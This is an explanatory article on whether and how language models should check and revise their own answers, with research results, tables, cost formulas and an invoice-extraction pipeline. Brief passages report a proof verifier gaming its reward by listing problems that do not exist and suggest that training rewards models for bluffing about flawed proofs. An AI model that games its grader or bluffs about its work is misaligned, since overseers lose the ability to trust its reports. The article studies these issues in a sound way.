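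On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's main problem was rejecting correct answers, not repeating mistakes. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery plans, and accepted only 6.5% of wrong colourings and 0.5% of wrong plans. The loop therefore discarded good answers and often ended with worse ones. On the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equalled 24 and still called it wrong.

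### Do newer models check plans better?

Later work shows that the prompt was a large part of the problem. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro and other models from 2024. They prompted the model to go through its plan action by action, state what each action requires, check that the requirements hold, and write down the resulting position of the blocks. If the model rejected its plan, it tried again, up to ten times.

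On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, this raised Gemini's accuracy from 49.8% to 85.5%. Taking a majority vote of five verdicts in each round raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with a perfect checker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% without voting.

On problems with three to seven blocks, self-checking raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%, but this gain depended on detailed instructions. When the researchers removed the rules of the problem from the checking prompt, accuracy fell to 74.4%. Removing the three numbered steps as well lowered it to 64.0%. A prompt that asked only for a chain of thought reached 57.5%, barely above the 56.1% for the first plans. Even with the full instructions, the checker erred mostly by accepting wrong plans.

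Reasoning models can judge such plans much more accurately. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked models whether plans from PlanBench, a set of planning problems, were valid. GPT-5, at a low reasoning setting, was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o. The published figures imply that GPT-4o rejected about a third of valid plans but accepted only about 3% of invalid ones, so it erred towards rejection, as GPT-4 had on graph colouring. The models hadn't written these plans, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-5 would accept its own mistakes.

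A checker can also lack the information it needs. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports an experiment in which four older models without built-in reasoning carried out plans one action at a time. An action that broke the rules ended the attempt. In one setup, the same model reviewed each action before it happened, but it saw only the history the acting model had seen and couldn't look up the current state.

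This review helped none of the models. With the review, forbidden actions ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks, compared with 67% without it. Because each rejected proposal used up a call, the share of attempts that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% to 15.0%. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend using a reliable program to block forbidden actions.

### What breaks the correlation

A program can help because it doesn't make the same mistakes as the model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), models translated planning problems into a formal language, and a planning program solved them. The models used error reports from a validation program to repair their translations. On four PlanBench tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 7% to 49% of the problems alone and 90% to 100% with the programs. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without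 the programs, so there was little room for them to improve its results.

The language model GPT-5-mini graded these results. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 results three times, a task's success rate varied by as much as 12 points. The gains on PlanBench are far larger.

Programs can still give wrong results when the model makes errors in the translation. On difficult problems from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 78% alone but 20% with the programs. Ramani and colleagues also had models translate plans into a formal description for a program to check. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 99.6% to 95.9% and GPT-4o's from 80.4% to 52.1%, even though these figures leave out translations that the program couldn't read.

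Running code can also miss an error when the same model wrote the tests, because the tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. A test with known correct results can expose an error that the model would repeat.

If the model never learned a fact, a calculation can't supply it, so the checker needs a document or database that contains it. That source must also be trustworthy, because untrusted text that misleads the model writing the draft can also mislead a checker that reads it.

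A different model may know the fact or interpret the task differently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This figure excludes errors that Llama made only some of the time, so the real overlap is larger.

Tan and colleagues also trained classifiers on a second model's activations as it read Qwen2.5 7B's answers. On science questions, a classifier using only Qwen2.5 7B's own activations detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.825. Adding the activations of a small Llama model raised this to 0.845, and adding those of Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. Using only the activations of Qwen2.5 72B, from the same family as the 7B model, gave 0.869, so a larger model helped more than a different family did.

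Choosing a different model doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Accurate models agreed substantially more often, as did models with the same developer or underlying architecture. Two of the best available models may therefore share more errors than one would expect from different models.

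On our invoice, a program that copies the figure beside "Balance due" would return 1,240.00 and reveal the error. If the model wrote the program and took "amount to pay" to mean the total, the program would copy 1,440.00 instead.

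## Do models that reason at length still gain from a second check?

A reasoning model may compare the total with the deposit before it writes the invoice record. Lu and colleagues found phrases that suggest such checking in 96% of Qwen3's answers, so a second call often starts from a draft that the model has already checked.

As with repeated rewrites, the errors that remain after long reasoning are likely to be the harder ones, so a second check should catch a smaller share of them. It also has more correct answers that it could make wrong. Strong models also have less to gain. For example, Gemini 3 Pro had already solved 97% of the SAT problems before Stav and colleagues asked it to check them.

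### What do the built-in checks find?

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, examined solutions to mathematics problems by four open reasoning models. They split each solution into steps at the line breaks and had GPT-5 label the steps in three stages:

1. Does the step comment on the model's own reasoning, for example by doubting the approach?
2. If so, does it change the approach (a *rethink*) or check an earlier result (a *recheck*)?
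3. If it is a recheck, does it find an error or only confirm the result?

The models' comments on their own reasoning often made up a third or more of all steps. For Qwen3 8B, 40–58% of these comments were rechecks, and about 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed an earlier result. The models commented most often on MATH500, which is easier than the AIME problems in the same study, so much of the checking went to results that were probably right.

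A recheck that overlooks an error also counts as confirming the result, so these figures don't show how many errors the models missed. The share varies with the problems and with how the rechecks are labelled. Long and colleagues later collected 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems, and GPT-5 judged that about 30% of them had found or corrected an error.

They used this collection to skip unnecessary rechecks. When a small classifier detects that the model is starting one, the software looks up the 30 most similar rechecks in the collection. If more than 80% of them were unnecessary, it inserts a sentence telling the model to move on. The table compares this with two cruder methods:

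| Method | Change in length | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skip every recheck | −11% to −13% | −1.4 to −2.5 points |
| Skip rechecks that are probably unnecessary | −8% to −9% | less than 1 point either way |
| Stop at the first possible final answer | −30% | −3.8 points |

The first two rows are averages for three models. The last row covers only Qwen3 8B and comes from an earlier paper that Long and colleagues cite. The selective method saved at most 16.8%. The saving of up to 20.3% in the abstract of *Self-Verification Dilemma* comes from skipping every recheck on MATH500.

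The rare corrections are therefore worth keeping. The method in the last row comes closest of the three to removing a second check, because it cuts everything the model writes after reaching an answer. That text rarely changes the answer, but cutting it lowered Qwen3 8B's score by almost four points. Some of the drop may have occurred because the model could no longer try new approaches.

### The same error in two places

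Models without this kind of training check themselves much less. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own response. In one example, a model corrected "The answer is 3" when the user gave this as the sum of 1 and 1, but when the same words appeared in its own response, it ended the response without correcting them.

Tsui measures this difference with the *self-correction blind spot*:

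blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative loss of accuracy when an error is in its own response rather than the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the user makes the error and 15% of the time when the error is its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average over 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%, which does not mean that they missed 64.5% of the errors.

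The effect was much smaller for errors the models had made themselves. When Tsui presented these as the user's errors, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model that makes an error often doesn't know the right answer, so changing the apparent author can't help it catch the error.

The two settings differ in the apparent author of the error and in whether the model has to write a new reply. The model must reply when the error is in the user's message, but it can stop when the error is in its own response. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these effects. A yes/no check and regenerate-and-correct both request a new reply, so they may avoid part of the blind spot even in the same conversation. Song had expected a fresh session to remove the blind spot, but first reviews in the same session did about as well as reviews in a fresh one.

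Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty response, which makes the model continue, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows how often models reached the right answer when the error was in their own response:

| Model without reasoning | Normal | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
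| Qwen3 32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

The reasoning versions had little or no blind spot. For most of these models, adding the word "Wait" closed nearly all of the gap. But every response in the test contained an error, so the results don't show how many correct answers "Wait" would spoil. Asking "Are you sure?" also looks useful when a test includes only wrong answers.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which usually show polished answers. The typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" in five common training sets for ordinary assistants, but 170 in one set written by a reasoning model. Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The improvement carried over to mathematics problems, even though over 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics.

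### Rewarding a better second attempt

Examples of corrections don't always teach a model when to correct itself. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems and then correct its solutions. They also trained it on several kinds of example made from its own work. The table converts their results into recovery and harm rates:

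| Training examples | First attempt | Second attempt | Recovery | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Its successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| The same, plus correct answers it kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Wrong answers paired with correct ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| The same, plus correct answers it kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

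Training on successful corrections alone made the harm slightly worse, since every example showed an answer being changed. Adding examples where the answer should stay the same made the model less likely to change its answers. In the last row, it corrected no wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, instead uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding only correct answers would encourage the model to give its best answer first and then repeat it unchanged. SCoRe therefore first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. It then trains both, with an extra reward for improvement between them. On these mathematics problems, the original model lost 11.2 points between its first and second attempts, while the model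 trained with SCoRe gained about 4, a difference of 15.6 points.

But a better second attempt doesn't guarantee better judgment. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) applied SCoRe to Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, then challenged their answers with arguments from other models. SCoRe improved the first answers, but the models still gave up correct ones about as often as before.

Without extra training, the two models accepted most valid corrections but also gave in to many wrong ones:

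| Model | Moved to the right answer when the challenger was right | Kept the right answer when the challenger was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 84.1% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.2% | 25.1% |

During training, Abbasloo and Cheng had the models argue against their own answers, decide whether the answer proposed in that argument was right, and then give a final answer. The reward covers the first answer, the verdict and the final answer, but not the opposing argument. It equally penalizes abandoning a correct answer and rejecting a valid correction. Averaged over 11 challengers, the share of correct answers abandoned was 25.3 points lower for Qwen and 36.1 points lower for Gemma than for models trained in more ordinary ways.

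This method makes the model give a verdict before it answers again, so it trains both kinds of check together. However, the tests involved objections from other models, so they provide less evidence about a second call that adds no new argument.

### Solving again or checking without solving

*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that allows a more direct comparison of the two kinds of check. The method uses examples in which a model solves a problem, checks its solution and tries again if the check fails. Each example contains up to four attempts, and the wrong attempts come from the model's own work.

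They tried two ways of checking. In *problem-solving verification*, the model solves the problem again and compares the answers. In *confirmative verification*, it has to check the answer without solving the problem again. Both end in a verdict, so the difference lies in the working. The table shows how three small models judged their first answers to 500 mathematics problems:

| Model | Way of checking | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
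|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Solve again | 67.0% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Check without solving | 78.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | Solve again | 67.4% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | Check without solving | 70.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Solve again | 56.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Check without solving | 68.0% | 17.2% |

Checking without solving caught more errors in every model than solving again did, the opposite of what Gemma's trivia answers would suggest, but it also rejected about twice as many correct answers. For Llama and Qwen2.5-Math, the gap between the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers rejected was almost the same with either method, so checking without solving mainly made them stricter. For Qwen2, solving again was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

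Overall, 73–80% of verdicts were right when the models solved the problem again, and 58–66% were right when they didn't. Ma and colleagues still chose to train without this step, because they thought a model solving a problem again was too likely to follow its earlier solution. The model could see that solution throughout, so solving again wasn't blind regeneration here.

The training raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score on the 500 problems from 51.0% to 81.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 84.4%. Most of this gain can't be due to checking alone, because training on the same number of long solutions from a reasoning model gave 80.2%, and the publicly available instruction-tuned version of the model already scored 83.2%.

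Training a model to check answers may also improve its first attempts. *SVSR* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for questions about images and found that the trained model did better even when it wrote no reasoning. If so, a separate check would have fewer errors to find.

### Learning when not to answer

For facts, more reasoning can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, but it may reveal that the model is guessing. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to check themselves before answering trivia questions. Their method, VeriFY, builds each training example in five steps:

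1. The model answers the question.
2. A stronger model writes a related question that tests this answer.
3. The first model answers the related question without seeing its original answer.
4. It answers the original question again, using what it wrote in the third step.
5. Another model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they don't, the example ends with a refusal to answer.

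After training, the model writes out this whole process in one response. Some training examples contain false answers, which the model might learn as facts, so the training leaves those answers visible but doesn't teach the model to produce them.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Correct answers now withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0% → 74.3% | 22.0% → 9.7% | 4.8% |
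| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% → 60.9% | 32.2% → 9.8% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% → 75.0% | 14.8% → 10.1% | 6.1% |

All figures are shares of the trivia questions. The models gave far fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, because the method mostly replaces errors with refusals.

Altinisik and colleagues also tested blind regeneration, in which the model refused to answer if its samples disagreed. On Gemma 2 9B, the result was nearly the same, with 74.0% correct and 11.3% wrong. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut wrong answers to 2.1% but also correct ones to 58.4%. A looser rule for disagreement might have narrowed that gap.

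Hiding false answers from the training target mainly made Gemma less cautious. Without this step, Gemma gave even fewer wrong answers (6.6%) but also fewer correct ones (70.5%).

The training also leaves out examples in which a wrong answer passed the check. Tan and colleagues studied these self-consistent errors, and the trained models probably still make many of them.

### Teaching a model to grade its own proofs

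A mathematical proof can reach a true conclusion through faulty steps, so comparing final answers isn't enough to check it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

The researchers first trained the verifier to list a proof's problems and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, using scores from mathematicians. But the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it listed problems the proof didn't have. The researchers therefore trained a second checker to test whether the listed problems were real. By that checker's ratings, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

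The model that writes the proofs then had to grade them as well. Its reward, apart from a requirement about format, is:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of its self-assessment

The second part depends on how closely the model's own grade matches the verifier's and on whether the problems it lists are real. A model whose proof has a fatal flaw gets no reward if it calls the proof perfect and up to 0.24 if it reports the flaw. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

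On difficult olympiad problems, the trained model's proofs improved when it could grade and rewrite them up to seven times. One reason is that it could detect that a proof was incomplete but often reached the length limit of one response before fixing everything, and a second call gave it more space. The verifier also graded the proofs in this test, so the measured improvement depends on how accurately it grades.

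For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. These scores come from checking combined with a very large number of attempts, so they don't show how much one extra check helps.

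### Generator, verifier and reviser

Some systems for research mathematics divide the work into separate model calls. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes an early example that solved five of the 2025 olympiad problems. It used models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in a cycle of checking and refining, and they did much worse without that cycle.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) presents Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system with three parts. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws and a reviser makes repairs. The cycle continues until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts. If it reaches the limit, it can report that it has found no solution, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as a key feature because it saves researchers time.

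All three parts use a Gemini model that already reasons at length. Feng and colleagues found that when the verifier saw the final solution without the reasoning behind it, the model could recognise flaws it had previously overlooked. They suggest that a long chain of thought can make a wrong solution look better supported than it is, or that training rewards the model for bluffing.

The best evidence that a separate check helps a strong reasoning model comes from comparing Aletheia, which has a separate verifier, with Deep Think, a Gemini system that uses extra computing to explore several ideas at once. On 30 olympiad-level proof problems, Aletheia scored 93%, higher than Deep Think scored on the same underlying model with any amount of computing the researchers tried. Aletheia also uses different prompts, so the verifier may not account for the whole difference.

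Another comparison favours Aletheia, because it used only research problems that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think solved eight of the 13 with about twice the computing.

The verifier still approves many wrong solutions when the problems are very hard. In December 2025, the researchers ran Aletheia on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 solutions, and mathematicians could clearly grade 200:

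| Judgment | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

Of the graded solutions, 68.5% were flawed, but this is not the verifier's false acceptance rate because it leaves out the wrong solutions that the verifier rejected. Aletheia returned a flawed solution to about one in five of the 700 problems. The 50 solutions to unintended questions resemble the error on our invoice, since the generator misread the task and the verifier accepted the result.

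*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test that added another check after Aletheia's own. In February 2026, two newer versions of the system attempted ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. Deep Think then reviewed every solution that Aletheia returned, with a prompt to analyse the problem independently, go through the solution line by line, and call it correct, wrong or fixable.

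This review accepted ten of 13 solutions, repaired two and rejected one. Experts judged nine of the 12 accepted or repaired solutions to be correct, although they disagreed about one of the nine. The other three were a repaired solution that still had a critical flaw, an accepted solution with too little justification and an accepted solution that relied on an outdated definition.

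## How should the two checks be combined for a given job?

Aletheia uses a verdict to decide when to rewrite. Other researchers have combined the two checks using only prompts and one ordinary model, with between two and about a hundred calls per question.

### Keep the answer if confident, otherwise revise it

The cheapest combination puts both checks in one prompt. In an early version, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Matters*, had a model answer a question, then told it to keep its answer if it was very confident and update it otherwise. If the answer changed, a third call asked the model to review both answers and give the best one. Each question therefore took two or three calls. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of questions:

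| Model | Draft | Told to find problems | Keep if confident | Keep if confident, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 70.3% | 66.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 67.9% | 64.4% | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4 | 85.1% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Mistral Medium | 74.8% | 57.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

A smaller test suggests why confidence might matter. GPT-3.5 answered 100 GSM8K problems several times and gave consistent answers to 87 of them. Telling it that its answer had problems lowered its accuracy on those 87 from 82.8% to 77.4%, but raised its accuracy on the other 13 from 27.7% to 39.2%. Disagreement between repeated answers is therefore a useful sign that a rewrite may help. But about 15 of the 87 consistent answers were wrong, and rewriting only when the answers disagree would leave those errors in place.

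The prompt may just discourage changes rather than measure confidence, since Li and colleagues count a model as confident if it keeps its answer after reading the prompt. Later tests of Llama 3 8B by Yang and colleagues support this. Their prompt encouraging confidence, based on the same idea, lowered both harm and recovery, so the break-even accuracy barely moved.

A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' self-reported scores were much higher than their actual accuracy and changed with the wording of the prompt. Some newer methods use a calculated score instead. *Reflective Confidence* (2025) pauses the model when its confidence in the latest group of tokens falls below a threshold, has it criticise and correct the partial solution, then lets it continue. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable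 Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) had a model correct any step with a score below 0.5, which improved results overall, though not equally in every setting.

### Recover a hidden part of the question

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification*, replaced the yes/no question with a problem whose answer the software already knows. Their method, ProCo, works like this:

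1. The model answers the question.
2. The software hides an important detail of the question, such as a number or a name, behind an X.
3. The model receives the altered question and its own answer, and works out X.
4. If X matches the hidden detail, the software keeps the answer.
5. If not, the model answers the original question again, with a hint that the answer is probably not the one it gave before. The new answer then goes through the same check, for up to three rounds.

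In one of the paper's examples, Jean is two years older than Mark, and two years ago Mark was 5 years older than half of Jan's age. Jan is 30, and the question is how old Jean is. GPT-3.5 first answered 19. The software replaced the 5 in the problem with X, and the model used its answer to calculate that X was 2. Because X should have been 5, the software rejected the answer. On the next attempt, the model gave the correct answer, 23, and the check gave X = 5. The model had made a mistake in the first check, because an answer of 19 actually gives X = 1. This did no harm because 19 was wrong anyway, but the same mistake while checking a correct answer would cause a false alarm.

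For our invoice, the software could hide the deposit. If the total is 1,440.00 and the amount to pay is also 1,440.00, the deposit must be zero, which doesn't match the 200.00 on the invoice. The software would also have to hide the "Balance due" line, because otherwise the model could work out the deposit from that line and ignore the draft.

The table compares ProCo with a method that tells the model to find mistakes in its answer and then revise it:

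| Model and task | Draft | Find mistakes and revise | ProCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 78.6% | 75.1% | 87.1% |
| GPT-3.5, AQuA (algebra) | 51.3% | 48.7% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 72.9% | 65.9% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 86.7% |

Most of ProCo's advantage over the other method on GSM8K seems to come from spoiling fewer answers. Wu and colleagues report that ProCo repaired 8.2% of answers and spoiled 2.5%, while the other method repaired 7.6% and spoiled 9.1%. These figures don't fully match the table, which shows a gain of 8.5 points. Repairing 8.2% of answers could add at most 8.2 points, even if none were spoiled.

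An arithmetic problem takes two calls if the first answer passes and at most seven if every check fails, not counting short calls that extract the final answers. Questions about facts need extra calls because several values of X may be acceptable. On one set of such questions, ProCo raised the share of exact matches from 38.2% to 47.0% in three rounds, using about 1,200 tokens per question. These results come from older models and short questions. The method also needs a detail that the answer determines.

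### Check and correct many drafts

With a larger budget, a system can correct several drafts separately and then take a vote. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *SETS*, used this procedure:

1. The model writes several drafts.
2. For each draft, it lists the conditions in the task, tests the draft against them and gives a verdict.
3. If it rejects a draft, it writes a new version after seeing the earlier attempts and the criticism of each.
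4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it accepts the draft or reaches a limit.
5. The software chooses the most frequent final answer.

With 20 drafts and up to three rounds of correction, this takes 40 to 140 calls. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the average number of calls in brackets. The third column is for the same loop with a single draft and up to five rounds.

| Task | One answer | One draft, checked and corrected | Vote among 100 answers | SETS |
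|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 43.4% | 59.5% (6) | 49.9% | 68.5% (87) |
| Meeting planning | 43.1% | 54.1% (5) | 48.8% | 59.6% (86) |
| Logic puzzles | 45.3% | 48.0% (3) | 52.2% | 60.7% (60) |
| MATH500 | 83.2% | 87.8% (3) | 87.8% | 89.3% (50) |
| AIME | 23.3% | 23.3% (6) | 32.2% | 33.3% (99) |
| Predicting a program's output | 53.2% | 74.9% (3) | 54.3% | 77.8% (59) |

SETS had the highest score on every task, but correcting a single draft often achieved most of the gain with a small fraction of the calls. When the model predicted a program's output, three calls added almost 22 points, and another 56 calls added only three more points. On AIME, correcting one draft didn't help, and SETS barely beat a plain vote.

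The effect of correction depends on how well the model judges its own drafts. On trip planning, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 94% of its wrong plans, and 98% of the plans it rejected were wrong. On MATH500, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 94.8% of the problems right before any correction, and only 15% of the answers it rejected were wrong. One round of correction lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points.

SETS also helped a small reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With up to a million output tokens per question, SETS beat a majority vote by 10.4 points on meeting planning and by 0.7 to 3.3 points on the other tasks. Chen and colleagues probably used the test questions to choose the best settings for each method, which would favour SETS because it has more settings to adjust.

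Few companies would pay for dozens of calls per invoice. Cheaper options include training a classifier to decide which drafts to rewrite, as Zhang did, or calling a stronger checker only when samples disagree.

### When is a rewrite worth the risk?

The break-even formula treats a repair and a spoiled answer as equally important. That is reasonable if every error costs the same. But a rewrite might mostly fix the spelling of suppliers' names while occasionally changing a correct amount. Let λ be the cost of a spoiled answer divided by the value of a repair. If A is the share of correct drafts, the average value of a rewrite, measured in repairs, is:

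value = (1 − A) × recovery − λ × A × harm

This is positive only when:

A < recovery / (recovery + λ × harm)

The extra call also costs money. If c is its price divided by the value of a repair, the rule becomes:

A < (recovery − c) / (recovery + λ × harm)

With the earlier recovery rate of 30% and harm rate of 5%, rewriting pays only if the drafts' accuracy is below these limits:

| Cost of a spoiled answer (λ) | Free call | Call costs 5% of a repair |
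|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 71% |
| 2 | 75% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 38% | 31% |

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Llama 3 70B answered 90.7% of GSM8K problems correctly. Rewriting corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers (the recovery rate) and spoiled 2.7% of its right ones (the harm rate), which raised its accuracy by two points. But if spoiling a right answer does twice as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, rewriting is worthwhile only when the model's initial accuracy is below 89.9%, so it would do more harm than good here.

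When a yes/no check sends rejected drafts to a person, the main cost is the review. Ignoring the price of the model call, the check is worth running if the share of rejected drafts that are wrong, multiplied by the value of fixing an error, is greater than the cost of a review.

That share can be very low. In *Embedding Confidence to Enhance Trust in AI Document Entity Extraction*, MacDonald, Khosravi and colleagues (2026) planted errors in job titles taken from résumés and had Gemma 3 4B judge the titles. In a test where 5% of titles were wrong, the model rejected 12.9% of the wrong titles and 5.1% of the correct ones. Only about 12% of the titles it rejected were therefore wrong, so reviewing a rejection would be worthwhile only if it cost less than about 12% of the value of fixing an error. A classifier trained on the model's activations caught 98.8% of the wrong titles with about the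 same false alarm rate, but it had been trained on the same kind of planted error. A larger model might also give better verdicts.

### What companies report

Instacart, a grocery delivery company, uses a yes/no check when it extracts details such as flavour and package size from product listings (Lin, *Scaling Catalog Attribute Extraction with Multi-modal LLMs*). The software uses a second prompt to ask whether the extracted value is correct, and treats the probability of "yes" as a confidence score. People review low-scoring values, and the company also regularly checks samples of new results. Lin doesn't report how many errors the check catches or misses.

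Reducto, which sells document-extraction software, combines verdicts with new attempts. Its *Introducing Deep Extract* describes a system that extracts data, checks it against the document and extracts it again until the result meets a set standard. For an invoice, the customer can require the line items to add up to the total. Reducto says the system extracted more than 28 million fields during testing and reaches 99–100% accuracy on the documents that matter most. Some customers had previously got only 10–20% of fields right with a general model.

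These gains come from very long documents, where models often skip rows. In a benchmark that Reducto commissioned from the company micro1, 225 documents averaged more than 88,700 fields each. Reducto's system found 99.6% of the required data and GPT-5.5 found 52.7%, according to Wu's *Reducto Deep Extract Leads Benchmark on Complex Document Extraction*. But Reducto's system also splits each document among several agents, so the benchmark doesn't show how much the checking contributed. A model has far fewer fields to miss in a five-field invoice.

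### How to run a pilot

Published rates vary so much that a company should measure its own. It should first improve the original prompt, because otherwise a second call can appear to help just by adding instructions that the prompt lacked.

In *Self-Refinement Strategies for LLM-based Product Attribute Value Extraction*, Brinkmann and Bizer (2025) had GPT-4o extract product details from two sets of listings. Adding definitions of each field raised its F1 score by 3.4 points on one set and 12.7 on the other. Adding ten solved examples instead raised it by 9.8 and 20.3 points. Self-correction produced no significant gain and greatly increased the cost.

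The pilot itself could then go as follows:

1. Choose a random sample of real documents and have people record the correct values without seeing the model's output.
2. Run the extraction prompt once and save the drafts.
3. Run the yes/no check and regenerate-and-correct separately on those same drafts.
4. Count how many correct and wrong drafts the yes/no check accepts and rejects.
5. Count the four transitions for the rewrite.
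6. Put the resulting rates into the cost rules.

The size of the sample depends on how precisely the company needs to know each rate. For a rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, at the usual 95% confidence level, the required number is:

n = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

To measure a harm rate near 5% to within 2 points, the company needs 0.05 × 0.95 × (1.96 / 0.02)², or about 456, correct drafts. Only correct drafts count because only a correct draft can be spoiled. If 80% of drafts are correct, the company needs about 570 in total.

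That sample contains only 114 wrong drafts, so it would measure a recovery rate of 30% to within about 8 points. It may also be too small to show whether rewriting helps. With a harm rate of 5%, the rewrite would repair about 34 drafts and spoil about 23, for a net gain of 11. The margin of error on that gain is about 15 drafts, so the true effect could be slightly negative.

Counting fields instead of documents makes a sample look larger than it is. Box, a document-storage company, gives the example of a customer who labels 15 fields on each of 30 invoices. That makes 450 fields, but a confusing layout can cause several errors on the same invoice. If the correlation between errors on one invoice is only 0.1, the 450 fields provide about as much information as 190 independent ones. Labeling more invoices from more suppliers would be better than labeling more fields on each invoice.

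### The finished invoice pipeline

For the invoice job, a company could combine the checks in five steps:

1. The model extracts the five fields.
2. A second call sees the invoice but not the draft. It first writes down the total, anything already paid and the balance, then all five fields.
3. A program converts dates and amounts to a common format and compares the two records field by field.
4. For each field that differs, another call compares both values with the invoice.
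5. A clerk decides any field that this call can't settle.

The prompt for the fourth step could look like this:

```
Here is an invoice.
(invoice text)
Two people read the amount still owed differently.
A: 1,240.00
B: 1,440.00
Quote the line that supports each value, if there is one.
Then answer A, B or unclear.
```

The software puts the values in random order, and the prompt doesn't identify the draft. Here the model should quote the "Balance due" line and choose A.

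To estimate the results, suppose the company processes 1,000 invoices, or 5,000 fields, under these invented assumptions:

- Each version has 4% of its fields wrong, so the draft contains 200 errors.
- The correlation between errors in the two versions is 0.5, and two wrong values for the same field always match.
- When the values differ, the fourth step picks the right one 75% of the time, picks the wrong one 5% of the time and answers "unclear" 20% of the time.
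- The clerk is always right.

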